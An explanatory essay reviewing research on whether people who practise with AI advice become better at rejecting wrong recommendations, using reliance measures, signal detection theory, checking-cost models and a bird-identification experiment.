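# Does Practice with AI Advice Improve People's Ability to Reject Wrong Advice?

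## What counts as getting better at rejecting wrong advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, software flags a suspicious lesion for a doctor, or a judge consults a risk score before setting bail. Lawmakers favour this arrangement because it keeps a responsible human in charge, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses. The arrangement assumes that the person will notice when the AI is wrong and overrule it.

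People often fail to notice when an AI's advice is wrong. We might hope they improve with practice, because someone who has handled a thousand cases with an AI adviser should know its weak spots better than a beginner does. Whether they do improve depends partly on what counts as improvement. Several obvious measures can rise even if the person learns nothing about where the AI fails, and one of them can stay flat despite substantial learning.

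### One case and its possible outcomes

A trainee dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and judges it harmless. She then sees the AI's recommendation, "malignant", and must give a final answer. Her first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer can each be right or wrong, so a yes/no task like this one has eight possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
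|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | rejects wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| wrong | right | right | accepts right advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | right | right | accepts right advice that matched her own answer |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance, against her own first answer too |
| wrong | wrong | right | rejects wrong advice that matched her own answer |
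| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance, though she was wrong already |

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use both words more narrowly, only for cases where the first answer and the advice disagree (the top four rows). From those rows they build two measures, relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR):

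RSR = cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer right and advice wrong

RAIR = cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right ÷ all cases with first answer wrong and advice right

If the trainee was right at first about ten moles that the AI got wrong, and kept her answer on seven of them, her RSR is 70%. Schemmer and colleagues call the two measures together the "appropriateness of reliance". A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both, which they regard as a theoretical goal. A 2023 experiment on learning uses the same two measures.

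They leave out the bottom four rows on purpose. When all three answers coincide, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right, they consider this collaboration more than reliance. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it excludes cases that matter to a question about practice. Suppose the trainee wrongly thinks a mole is harmless and the AI agrees, but the heatmap shown with its advice highlights a stray hair instead of the mole. She looks again and changes her mind. She has caught an AI error in a case she could not solve alone, but RSR does not count it. Such cases may be common in tasks with many possible answers, since a person who cannot name a bird can still see that it isn't a pelican. Lay workers are seldom right at first on hard cases, so they contribute few cases to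 the RSR calculation.

RSR can also fail to reflect progress that comes from knowing the task better. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 moles. Before practice, the trainee's first answer is right for 8 of them, and she keeps that answer for 6, an RSR of 75%. A year later, her first answer is right for 16, and she keeps it for 12. She now rejects twice as much wrong advice, but her RSR is still 75%.

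A high RSR doesn't necessarily mean that people can spot wrong advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, RSR was about 72% and RAIR about 30%. They gave up a right first answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, about as often as they gave up a wrong first answer for right advice. This suggests that most of the 72% was reluctance to change their minds, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as evidence that people could tell when the advice was wrong. In the group that also saw which words had weighed most in the AI's classification, RAIR was higher (39%) and RSR was about the same (69%), which suggests that these people could tell right advice from wrong to a small degree.

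### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for separating skill from reluctance. It applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* uses the example of a radiologist searching a scan for a tumour. Finding a real tumour is a hit, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who oversee AI and have to detect faulty outputs. Rejecting wrong advice is then a hit, and rejecting right advice is a false alarm.

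The model works like this. Each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the person who reads it. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, since some wrong advice looks fine and some right advice looks odd. The person rejects whatever arouses more suspicion than a certain level, and that level is the acceptance threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong advice arouses and the average that right advice arouses, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, then

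d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, F is the share of right advice that the person rejects, and z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of one half gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 yes/no cases. Before practice, a person rejects 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones. H is therefore 0.30 and F is 0.10, their z values are −0.52 and −1.28, and d′ is 0.76. Rejecting wrong advice in a yes/no task always gives the right answer, so the 6 wrong recommendations rejected and the 72 right ones accepted make 78 correct decisions. Two people start with these results and then practise.

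| | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | d′ | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 6 | 8 | 0.76 | 78 |
| Person A, after practice | 12 | 8 | 1.53 | 84 |
| Person B, after practice | 12 | 32 | 0.51 | 60 |

Both now reject twice as much wrong advice, so a study that reported only that figure would show the same progress for both. But Person A has learned to see a difference between wrong and right advice that they couldn't see before, while Person B has become warier of all advice. B has even become a little worse at telling the two apart. B rejected 32 right recommendations along with 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If B had only become more willing to reject advice, with no change in the ability to spot errors, rejecting those 12 would have meant rejecting about 25 right ones.

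B now catches 6 more errors but makes 24 more needless rejections. B's employer still benefits if an accepted error does more than four times the damage of a needless rejection. But telling people to doubt the AI more could shift their threshold for rejecting advice quickly, without any practice.

Measured discrimination tends to be weak. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied a model of this kind to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice in 34% of cases and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 80%. These rates are in effect a RAIR and an RSR, and as in the hotel-review results, people mostly kept their own answers. The formula gives a d′ of roughly 0.43 for these two averages, which is lower than Person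 B's, although the comparison is loose because the averages cover only cases of disagreement. Berger and colleagues conclude that people distinguish right from wrong advice too poorly and take too little advice overall.

### Why final accuracy is not enough

People's final decisions can become more accurate without any improvement in their ability to reject wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In one of their constructed examples, an AI is right in 70% of cases. One person rejects all of the wrong advice and more than half of the right advice. Another rejects none of the wrong advice and a seventh of the right advice. Both end up with 60% correct decisions. If each had started at 50%, a study that measured only accuracy would show the same improvement for both, even though the second person accepted all of the wrong advice.

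The overall rate at which people accept advice is no better as a guide. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean that this rate is higher than the AI's accuracy, and "under-reliance" to mean that it is lower, which is looser than the case-by-case usage. By their definition, Person A, who accepts 80 recommendations from an AI that is right 80 times in 100, neither over-relies nor under-relies on it. Yet she accepts 8 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 correct ones.

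The acceptance rate does limit how accurate a person can be. If an AI is right 80% of the time, nobody who accepts 60% of its advice or less can beat the AI working alone, however well they choose. Person B accepts 56%, so B cannot beat the AI. Person A makes 84 correct decisions, compared with the AI's 80. If A would make fewer than 84 unaided, the pair has achieved what researchers call human–AI synergy.

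Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much people lose by following AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's own answer and the AI's, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. They then restrict this decision-maker to following the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, while still choosing the best occasions for it. The drop in payoff under that restriction is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between the restricted decision-maker and the real participants, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

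Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but correcting this would have gained them very little, because nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows how each case turned out, which inflates the discrimination loss. They reran the analysis with a coarser benchmark that removes this advantage and reached the same conclusion.

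### What there is to learn

If the losses come from poor discrimination, there are at least three things a person might need to learn to discriminate better, and learning one does not necessarily mean learning the others.

The trainee can learn the task. As she sees more moles, she learns what melanoma looks like and can recognise wrong advice because she knows the answer. This helps her reject wrong advice from any AI and judge moles when no AI is available.

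She can also learn the AI's pattern of errors. Perhaps this system tends to call a mole malignant whenever there is pen ink on the skin. Once she has noticed this, she can discount its advice on inked skin without being any better at dermatology. Such a mental model only helps if the errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. If the errors are purely random, case-by-case judgement is useless, and the best policy is to follow whichever of the two, person or AI, is right more often. Knowledge of the AI's errors also goes out of date when a new version replaces the old one.

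The third thing is her own strengths and limits. When she disagrees with the AI, she has to judge which of them is more likely to be right, and she cannot do that from the AI's record alone. If she knows that she is good at judging moles on the back but poor at judging marks under a fingernail, she can keep her own answer on the first and accept the AI's on the second. This can raise discrimination even if her skill at the task and her understanding of the AI don't change.

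Getting better at rejecting wrong advice is different from trusting the AI more or less. Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while reliance is what people do with its advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues criticise many studies for conflating the two. A person who loses trust in the AI after a bad week may reject more wrong advice the next week without having learned anything about which advice is wrong. Attention can also drift as the work becomes routine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists lapses of attention and motivation, along with poor training, among the reasons people miss signs that something is wrong. So people may reject wrong advice less often after months on the job without having forgotten anything they learned.

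Expertise in a task's domain is different from experience with the AI, so a dermatologist with twenty years of practice can still be a beginner with new software. Experts know much more about the domain than lay workers do, but researchers draw the line in different places. In the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, experts are doctors with at least five years of experience in the procedure. Elsewhere in their paper, they sort people into thirds by accuracy without the AI, which is closer to measuring skill than seniority. Neither method measures how well someone knows the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

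### What a study has to measure

A study of practice has to score responses to wrong advice and right advice separately. Otherwise, people who have learned to recognize wrong advice look the same as people who have started rejecting all advice more often. The study also has to compare early cases with late ones, because an average over the whole session doesn't show whether people improved. Both the early and late blocks need to include wrong advice, and the cases need to be shuffled so that the late ones are not simply easier.

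A study also needs a comparison group. If people reject wrong advice better after judging 200 moles with an AI, they may just have become better at judging moles. A second group that judges the same 200 without AI advice shows how much of the gain to expect from that alone. Testing everyone without the AI before and after the practice also shows how much better they have become at judging moles on their own. To find out whether people have learned the AI's pattern of errors, researchers can ask them to predict where it will fail, or swap in a different AI and see whether the gain remains.

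Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice makes it possible to calculate RSR and RAIR, but it changes the behaviour being measured. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and in much real work the advice is visible from the start. In an image-classification study by Tejeda and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer first accepted less advice and were less accurate than people who saw the task and advice together. RSR figures from the two-step procedure may therefore overstate how well people resist wrong advice at work.

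The last difficulty is luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who accepts 7 of 10 recommendations from an AI that gets 7 of 10 right, still beats the AI about 18% of the time. Even the rise from 6 to 12 rejections in 20 cases in the example above is hard to distinguish from chance in a single person. Studies therefore need many participants or many wrong recommendations, and a good AI makes few wrong ones. Experimenters get round this by raising the share of wrong advice. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time on its test data, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of the advice people saw was wrong. This gives usable numbers after 16 reviews, but it also gives participants far more wrong advice to learn from than they would get using the same system at work.

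## Theory: why practice could help or harm

Whether practice helps people reject wrong advice depends on how much they can learn from the few errors they see at work, and on whether they still look for errors after the AI has been right several hundred times.

### How practice could help

As the trainee learns more dermatology, she will more often know the right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. How much this helps depends on how accurate she is compared with the AI. Suppose the AI judges 80% of moles correctly, she judges 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 44 moles in 100, and the AI is wrong on only 12 of those, so she does best to follow its advice every time. If practice raises her accuracy to 80%, they disagree on 32, and each is right on half of them. At 90%, they disagree on 26 and the AI is wrong on 18 of those, so she does best to keep her own answer.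 She can therefore improve a great deal at dermatology before disagreeing with the AI becomes a good reason to reject its advice.

A doctor can learn when to reject an AI's advice sooner if she knows which moles she judges well. Suppose she correctly judges 95% of moles on the back and 45% of marks under a fingernail, and sees equal numbers of each, while the AI is right 80% of the time on both. If she knew only her 70% average, she would always defer to the AI. If she knew her accuracy on each type, she could trust herself on backs and the AI on nails, and be right 87.5% of the time.

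People seem to have room to improve at rejecting wrong advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In 36% of cases, people's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, they made their prediction less accurate after seeing the algorithm's.

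Repeated cases can also show people where the AI fails, as with the inked moles. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* calls this learning about an AI, which helps people judge how much weight to give its advice. The paper distinguishes this from learning from an AI, which improves the decisions people make on their own.

### The expert analogy

Much of the optimism about practice rests on an analogy between learning and expertise. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) argue that lay workers who pick up knowledge while working with an AI become more like experts, who know more about their domain and, as Nourani and colleagues found in 2020, are better at correcting AI errors. Learning should therefore raise RSR, the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues expected RAIR to rise as well,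 partly because people who know more can better judge the limits of their own expertise and see when to follow the AI.

The analogy assumes that practice with the AI teaches the skills that experts have. A senior dermatologist spent years making her own diagnoses and learning from colleagues and laboratory reports when she was wrong. A trainee using the AI sees its answer almost as soon as she starts to think, and she often never finds out whether it was right. After a year of this, she could be quick at reading the software's output without having learned much about skin disease.

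Experts are also a selected group. People who are bad at judging moles may leave dermatology, so the gap between experts and lay workers probably overstates how much the same practice would help an average beginner.

Experts and lay workers also differ in how willing they are to take advice. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to discount even good recommendations, while novices tend to follow poor ones. Some of the experts' success in rejecting wrong AI advice may therefore come from a general reluctance to take advice. If so, trainees who became more like them would also reject more correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues recognize this risk and call the effect of learning "ambiguous", because people might decide that they have learned enough to manage without the AI. Trainees could therefore start rejecting correct advice just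 because they feel like experts.

Experts may correct more AI errors simply because their first answers are right more often, but RSR doesn't measure that kind of gain.

### Few errors, and fewer that anyone notices

If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a person who learns of every error will see an average of 3 in 60 cases, and has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none in the first 20. If the person notices only 60% of the errors, the average falls to 1.8 and the chance of noticing none in the first 20 rises to about 54%.

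Learning a pattern in the AI's errors takes longer than learning that errors occur. Suppose 10 moles in every 100 have ink on them, and the AI is wrong about 3 of those 10 and about 2 of the other 90. The pattern is strong, since the error rate is 30% for inked moles and about 2% for the rest. But a trainee who practices on 60 cases would see only about six inked moles, and the AI would be wrong about fewer than two of them on average. If there were two such errors, the trainee would have to notice both and connect them to the ink, despite also seeing four inked moles that the AI judged correctly.

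Accepted errors are especially easy to miss, because people usually stop examining a case once they accept the advice. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" ones, where it is absent or biased. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who learns the next day whether her forecast of rain was right.

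Working with an AI adviser can be a kind or wicked learning environment, depending on the feedback that follows each decision. The trainee sends suspicious moles to the laboratory and sends patients with harmless-looking ones home. If she accepts the AI's advice when it wrongly labels a mole malignant, she learns of the mistake from the laboratory report within days. But a melanoma that she and the AI both took for harmless may turn up two years later at another hospital. The reports she receives are accurate, but they cover only the moles she sent, so the AI seems to raise false alarms and hardly ever miss a cancer. She may therefore learn to reject "malignant" advice more often, although it is more dangerous to reject than "harmless" advice.

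*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models this situation formally. A decision-maker gets a machine's recommendation on a series of high-stakes tasks and updates her belief about whether the machine is better than she is. But she finds out whether it was right only when she decides to act. Under some conditions, she never determines which of them is better, and keeps overruling the machine regularly without ever dismissing it. She can also end up believing that the machine is better when it isn't. In this model, more experience doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

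Prompt and complete feedback can still mislead if practice differs from the job. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, traces the idea to *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. The two settings are where people acquire information and where they use it. A training course in which half the AI's advice is wrong gives people plenty of errors to study, but it also teaches them to expect that error rate. If they take that expectation to a job where the AI is wrong in one case out of 20, they will reject a lot of correct advice.

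### When checking stops paying

Apart from these failures of learning, a person can learn correctly how reliable the AI is and catch fewer of its errors as a result.

Take a clerk who approves invoices on an AI's recommendation. She can accept the recommendation as it stands or check it against the paperwork, which takes £2 of her time. A check catches 60% of errors, and an error that gets through costs the firm £50. Checking pays when

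error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the left side is £3 and she should check. If it is wrong in 5%, the left side is £1.50 and she shouldn't. The break-even error rate is about 6.7%.

Suppose she first believes that the error rate is 10%, learns over several months that it is 5%, and stops checking. Her new belief is correct and her decision saves the firm money, but she now catches none of the errors, down from 60%. This isn't complacency as usually defined, because she isn't checking less than the error rate warrants. More errors can get through even when the AI is more accurate, because people may check it less. If 10 of 100 invoices contain errors and she checks them all, she misses 4 errors, but if only 5 contain errors and she checks none, she misses all 5.

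Practice can also make checking worthwhile again. If experience with invoices raises her catch rate from 60% to 90%, a check at the 5% error rate is worth £2.25, which is more than it costs. Checking is also worthwhile if she gets faster and a check costs only £1. But if she would bear only half of the £50 loss herself, she has no selfish reason to check even at the 10% error rate, because with a 60% catch rate a check would be worth only £1.50 to her.

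The calculation changes most if she learns where the errors are. Suppose 10 of every 100 invoices are in foreign currencies, and those 10 account for 3 of the 5 errors.

| What the clerk checks | Errors caught (of 5) | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | £0 | £250 | £250 |
| Everything | 3 | £200 | £100 | £300 |
| Foreign invoices only | 1.8 | £20 | £160 | £180 |

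If the clerk knows the pattern, selective checking is the most efficient policy, catching more than a third of the errors for a tenth of the effort. But she may never discover the pattern if she stopped checking when she learned the average error rate.

A real check can be longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend looking for an error in an AI's draft. If an error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. The worker wants to minimise total time, including the time other people later spend on errors that got through. If a missed error costs c minutes and repairing a found one costs R, checking stops paying when the AI's error rate falls below

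q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate, q, is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ q†). At an error rate of 10%, the worker checks each draft for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the errors. At 2%, the worker checks for about 4 minutes and catches 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate drops below the threshold.

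This worker knows the AI's error rate, but real workers have to estimate it. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, so 20 good drafts are far too few to justify checking less. When the error rate is well above the threshold, a worker who underestimates it tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the extra errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, which checked less and missed more errors when told that the error rate was lower than it was, but he has not tested it on people.

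### Checking as the source of learning

In these models, a person who checks less catches fewer errors at the time. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds that the person will also learn less. The theory concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, such as the claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. They see an AI's verdict first, and afterwards they get a correct explanation from another source. This explanation gives the rule that decides the case, such as that results from trained athletes may not apply to people who don't train.

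In Hogarth's terms, this is a kind environment because everyone finds out the right answer and the reason for it. Trattner argues that an AI that is always right could still teach people less than one that sometimes errs, because people who believe the AI is reliable copy its verdict without examining the evidence. In his model, each attempt to apply the rule strengthens the person's memory of it, even when the attempt fails, and reading the explanation without having tried strengthens it much less.

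Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims and took a test without the AI 90 days later. When the AI was always right and they were told so, they checked 16% of claims on average. They checked 40% when it was always right but they were told that it made mistakes, and 57% when it did make mistakes. Compared with the first condition, typical test scores were 2.4 points higher in the second and 3.6 points higher in the third. The simulation is not evidence that people learn this way, because its assumptions determine the direction of these gains and no people took part. The weakest assumption may be that reading an explanation teaches little, since Trattner acknowledges that novices learn well from studying worked examples.

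The test measures how well people judge without the AI. Trattner expects people who do better on it to reject more of the AI's wrong verdicts, and no more of its right ones, provided they check verdicts as often when they use the AI again. The clerk's case gives a reason to doubt that they will check as often. The theory also doesn't cover practice without correct feedback, or everyday oversight, where errors go unnoticed. Much work with AI advice happens under such conditions.

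### Models of people who learn from an AI

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, ask what an AI should show a person who is still learning. In their model the AI recommends no answer. It chooses which facts a doctor sees, such as which tests to run, and the doctor then predicts the patient's risk, weighting each result by how much she believes it matters. If aᵢ is the true weight of test i and hᵢ is the weight she gives it, her expected squared error is

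sum of aᵢ² over tests not run + sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over tests run

plus a constant if her idea of the average risk is off. A test that isn't run costs her the information in it, and a test that is run costs her whatever she misunderstands about it.

In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her error is 0.14 with no tests. Running all three raises it to 0.2525 because she overrates the first. Running only the second and third lowers it to 0.0925, the lowest possible, so an AI that aims to minimize error for today's patient will withhold the most informative test from her.

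Now suppose she learns the true weight of a test by using it once. If the AI keeps showing her only the second and third tests, her error falls to 0.09 and stays there. If it shows her all three, she predicts badly for the first patient and perfectly after that, and by the third patient her total error is lower than it would be with two tests. Noti and colleagues prove that the AI should choose more informative tests when its designers value the future more and when the doctor learns more efficiently.

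This model covers only task learning. It shows how assistance that suits a person's present knowledge can preserve her misunderstandings, and a doctor who has never learned to read the first test can't use it to catch an error. But Noti and colleagues assume that each time she uses a test, her beliefs about it move closer to the truth, whatever feedback she gets. The model can therefore be used to work out which practice would teach her most if practice teaches at all, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

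Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, look at what happens when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. Both estimate an unknown quantity by averaging noisy clues about it. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who allowed for the overlap could never do worse, on average, by seeing the AI's estimate. But people often treat two sources as independent when both rest on the same facts, which is known as correlation neglect. The dermatologist who thinks "it looks malignant to me, and the AI agrees" may be counting the same ragged edge twice. For a person who does this, the expected squared error is

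1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ's measure the precision of the starting knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). It follows that an AI always helps if less than half of its information overlaps with the person's. If more than half does, a weak AI increases her error, and only a sufficiently strong one reduces it.

Amin and colleagues hold the person's knowledge fixed and leave learning over repeated use to future work, but their formula suggests how learning could backfire. If all three τ's equal 1 and a quarter of the AI's clues overlap with the trainee's, her error is 0.50 alone and 0.39 with the AI. If she then learns another half of the AI's clues by working with it, her own precision rises to 1.5 and the overlap to three quarters. She is now better at dermatology, and her error alone falls to 0.40. But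 her error with the AI rises to 0.41, because she takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of what it taught her. She will also find it harder to catch errors that come from shared clues, because those clues mislead her too.

If practice taught her to allow for the overlap, her error with the AI would be about 0.38 before and after she learned its clues. Under the formula, then, practice can help or harm, depending on whether it teaches her the AI's clues or teaches her when the AI's agreement is informative.

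### What experiments could refute

If people rejected more wrong advice after practice, nearly all of the optimistic accounts could explain it, but so could greater wariness of all advice. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change something for which they predict different results.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task knowledge | People whose unaided accuracy rises get better at telling wrong advice from right, whichever AI gives it | Unaided accuracy rises and discrimination doesn't |
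| Knowledge of the AI's errors | Practice helps more when the errors follow a pattern, and the extra gain vanishes with a new AI that fails elsewhere | Patterned and random errors lead to equal gains |
| Knowledge of one's own limits | People who learn where they are accurate keep the right answers more selectively | They judge their own accuracy better but choose no better when they disagree with the AI |
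| Expert analogy | Practice with the AI builds the unaided skill that experts have | Accuracy rises with the AI and stays flat without it |
| Kind and wicked environments | People learn more when they hear how every case turned out | People without feedback improve just as much |
| Checking effort | People who come to believe that the AI errs less often check less and catch a smaller share of its errors | Checking doesn't change with the believed error rate |
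| Trattner | Once the task forces people to check, doubting the AI adds nothing to what they learn | Doubters still learn more |
| Noti and colleagues | People correct their beliefs about facts that the AI repeatedly shows them | Those beliefs don't move towards the truth |
| Amin and colleagues | A weak AI makes people less accurate when most of its information duplicates theirs | It helps them anyway |

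Wariness would lower accuracy in cases where the advice or the claim was right. In Trattner's simulation, a general shift towards caution lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims that people should have accepted and raised it by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds of claim. The shift was almost the same for practised and unpractised rules. Real learning raised accuracy only on the practised rules and didn't lower it on claims that people should have accepted.

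Trattner's own central prediction is that two groups will not differ, which is harder to test. He estimates that ruling out a difference of more than 2 points would require about 530 people per group, and ruling out one of more than 1 point would require about 2,100 per group.

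## An experiment linking learning to the rejection of wrong advice

According to the expert analogy, people who learn a task while working with an AI should get better at rejecting its wrong advice, as experts do. Schemmer and colleagues, who drew the analogy, tested it in an experiment. They measured how much people learned about birds while an AI advised them, and how often the same people kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

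### Sixteen black birds

In April 2023, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Participants had to identify birds in photographs as American crows, groove-billed anis, shiny cowbirds or boat-tailed grackles. In pilot runs, people had relied on colour, which is an unreliable guide to these species, so the researchers used only photographs of consistently black birds.

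Participants first saw one example of each species and took a test on eight photographs without the AI. In each of the next 16 cases, they named the bird, saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. They then took a second eight-photograph test without the AI, and Schemmer and colleagues measured learning as the change in score between the tests. Participants earned £1.50 plus 5p for each correct decision. They weren't told the correct answers during the 16 cases or how accurate the AI was. The AI identified 88% of photographs correctly, but the researchers chose the cases so that half of its advice was wrong.

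Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the AI's advice. The other half also saw example photographs. Some showed the species the AI named, and two showed the most similar-looking birds from the species it ranked second.

These examples can teach people something even when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI calls a grackle a crow. The photographs beside its answer show crows and, if grackle was the AI's second choice, grackles too. Their labels come from the dataset, not the AI, so they are right even when the advice is wrong. A participant who compares the birds' bills can learn how the two species differ. She can also reject the advice by matching the bird in front of her to the examples, without remembering anything afterwards.

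The labels may be essential. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used the same bird dataset but left the labels off the examples. RSR was 79.3% with examples and 88.8% without them.

### What people learned

Schemmer and colleagues analysed the results of 94 people. The second-test scores below follow from the first-test scores and the learning they report.

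| | Advice alone (48 people) | Advice with examples (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First test (of 8) | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Second test (of 8) | 4.35 | 4.89 |
| Learning | −0.19 | +0.63 |
| RSR | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| RAIR | 57.8% | 66.0% |

Guessing would give a score of 2, so both groups knew something about the birds after the introduction. People who saw only the advice learned nothing measurable from the 16 cases. People who also saw examples improved their score by about two thirds of a photograph on average. The difference in learning between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

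That result is fragile. Schemmer and colleagues say they corrected for running several tests, but an uncorrected test on their figures gives a p-value of 0.04, and correcting for just two tests would raise it to about 0.08. They also excluded a participant in the examples group whose score fell by five. Including that person lowers the group's gain to about 0.51 and raises the uncorrected p-value to about 0.09. On the other hand, they excluded four people who scored zero on the first test, at least three of them from the examples group, and those scores could only have stayed the same or risen.

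People may well have learned about birds from the labelled photographs. But nobody in the experiment studied the photographs without an AI, so people might have learned just as much from a field guide.

RSR and RAIR were both higher in the examples group, though neither difference was significant. A change in participants' overall willingness to accept advice would have moved the two measures in opposite directions, so the pattern is weak evidence of better discrimination between right and wrong advice. Calculated from the group averages, d′, a measure of discrimination, is about 0.58 with advice alone and 1.07 with examples. But the experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion. The spread of RSR scores is compatible with a true difference anywhere from 2 points in favour of advice alone to 21 points in favour of examples. If examples do raise RSR by the 9.7 points observed, an experiment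 of this size would produce a significant difference less than 40% of the time.

Each person's RSR also depends on very few cases. Each participant saw eight pieces of wrong advice, and if their first answers were right about as often as in the tests, only four or five of those cases counted. Giving up one more right answer would lower a person's RSR by more than 20 points.

### The link from learning to RSR

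Across both groups, people who learned more had slightly higher RSR. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), so differences in learning accounted for about 3% of the variation in RSR. The correlation between learning and RAIR was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

The result that Schemmer and colleagues emphasise comes from a structural equation model, here a set of regressions fitted together. One regression predicts learning from a person's first-test score and whether they saw examples. Two others predict RSR and RAIR from learning and those same two variables. Researchers draw the result as a diagram, with an arrow for each link and a number showing its strength.

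In this model, seeing examples was associated with an increase in learning of 0.68 photographs, and each one-photograph increase was associated with an RSR about 5 points higher. Both links were significant. If both were causal, examples would raise RSR by 0.68 × 5 = 3.4 points through learning, about a third of the observed difference. Schemmer and colleagues don't report a test of this combined effect. They found no link between learning and RAIR in the full sample, and no significant direct link between examples and either RAIR or RSR. They conclude that learning makes people better at judging when to rely on themselves.

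### How much of the learning was luck

The paper's text describes the effect of initial knowledge on learning as positive, but the number in the diagram is −0.5. Schemmer's dissertation, *From Competition to Complementarity* (2023), repeats both the sentence and the number.

The averages confirm the diagram. Learning was 0.82 photographs higher in the examples group than in the other group. In the model, the examples account for 0.68 of this difference, and the groups' different starting points account for the remaining 0.14. The examples group started 0.28 photographs lower, and −0.5 × −0.28 = 0.14. Each extra photograph that people got right on the first test therefore went with half a photograph less learning.

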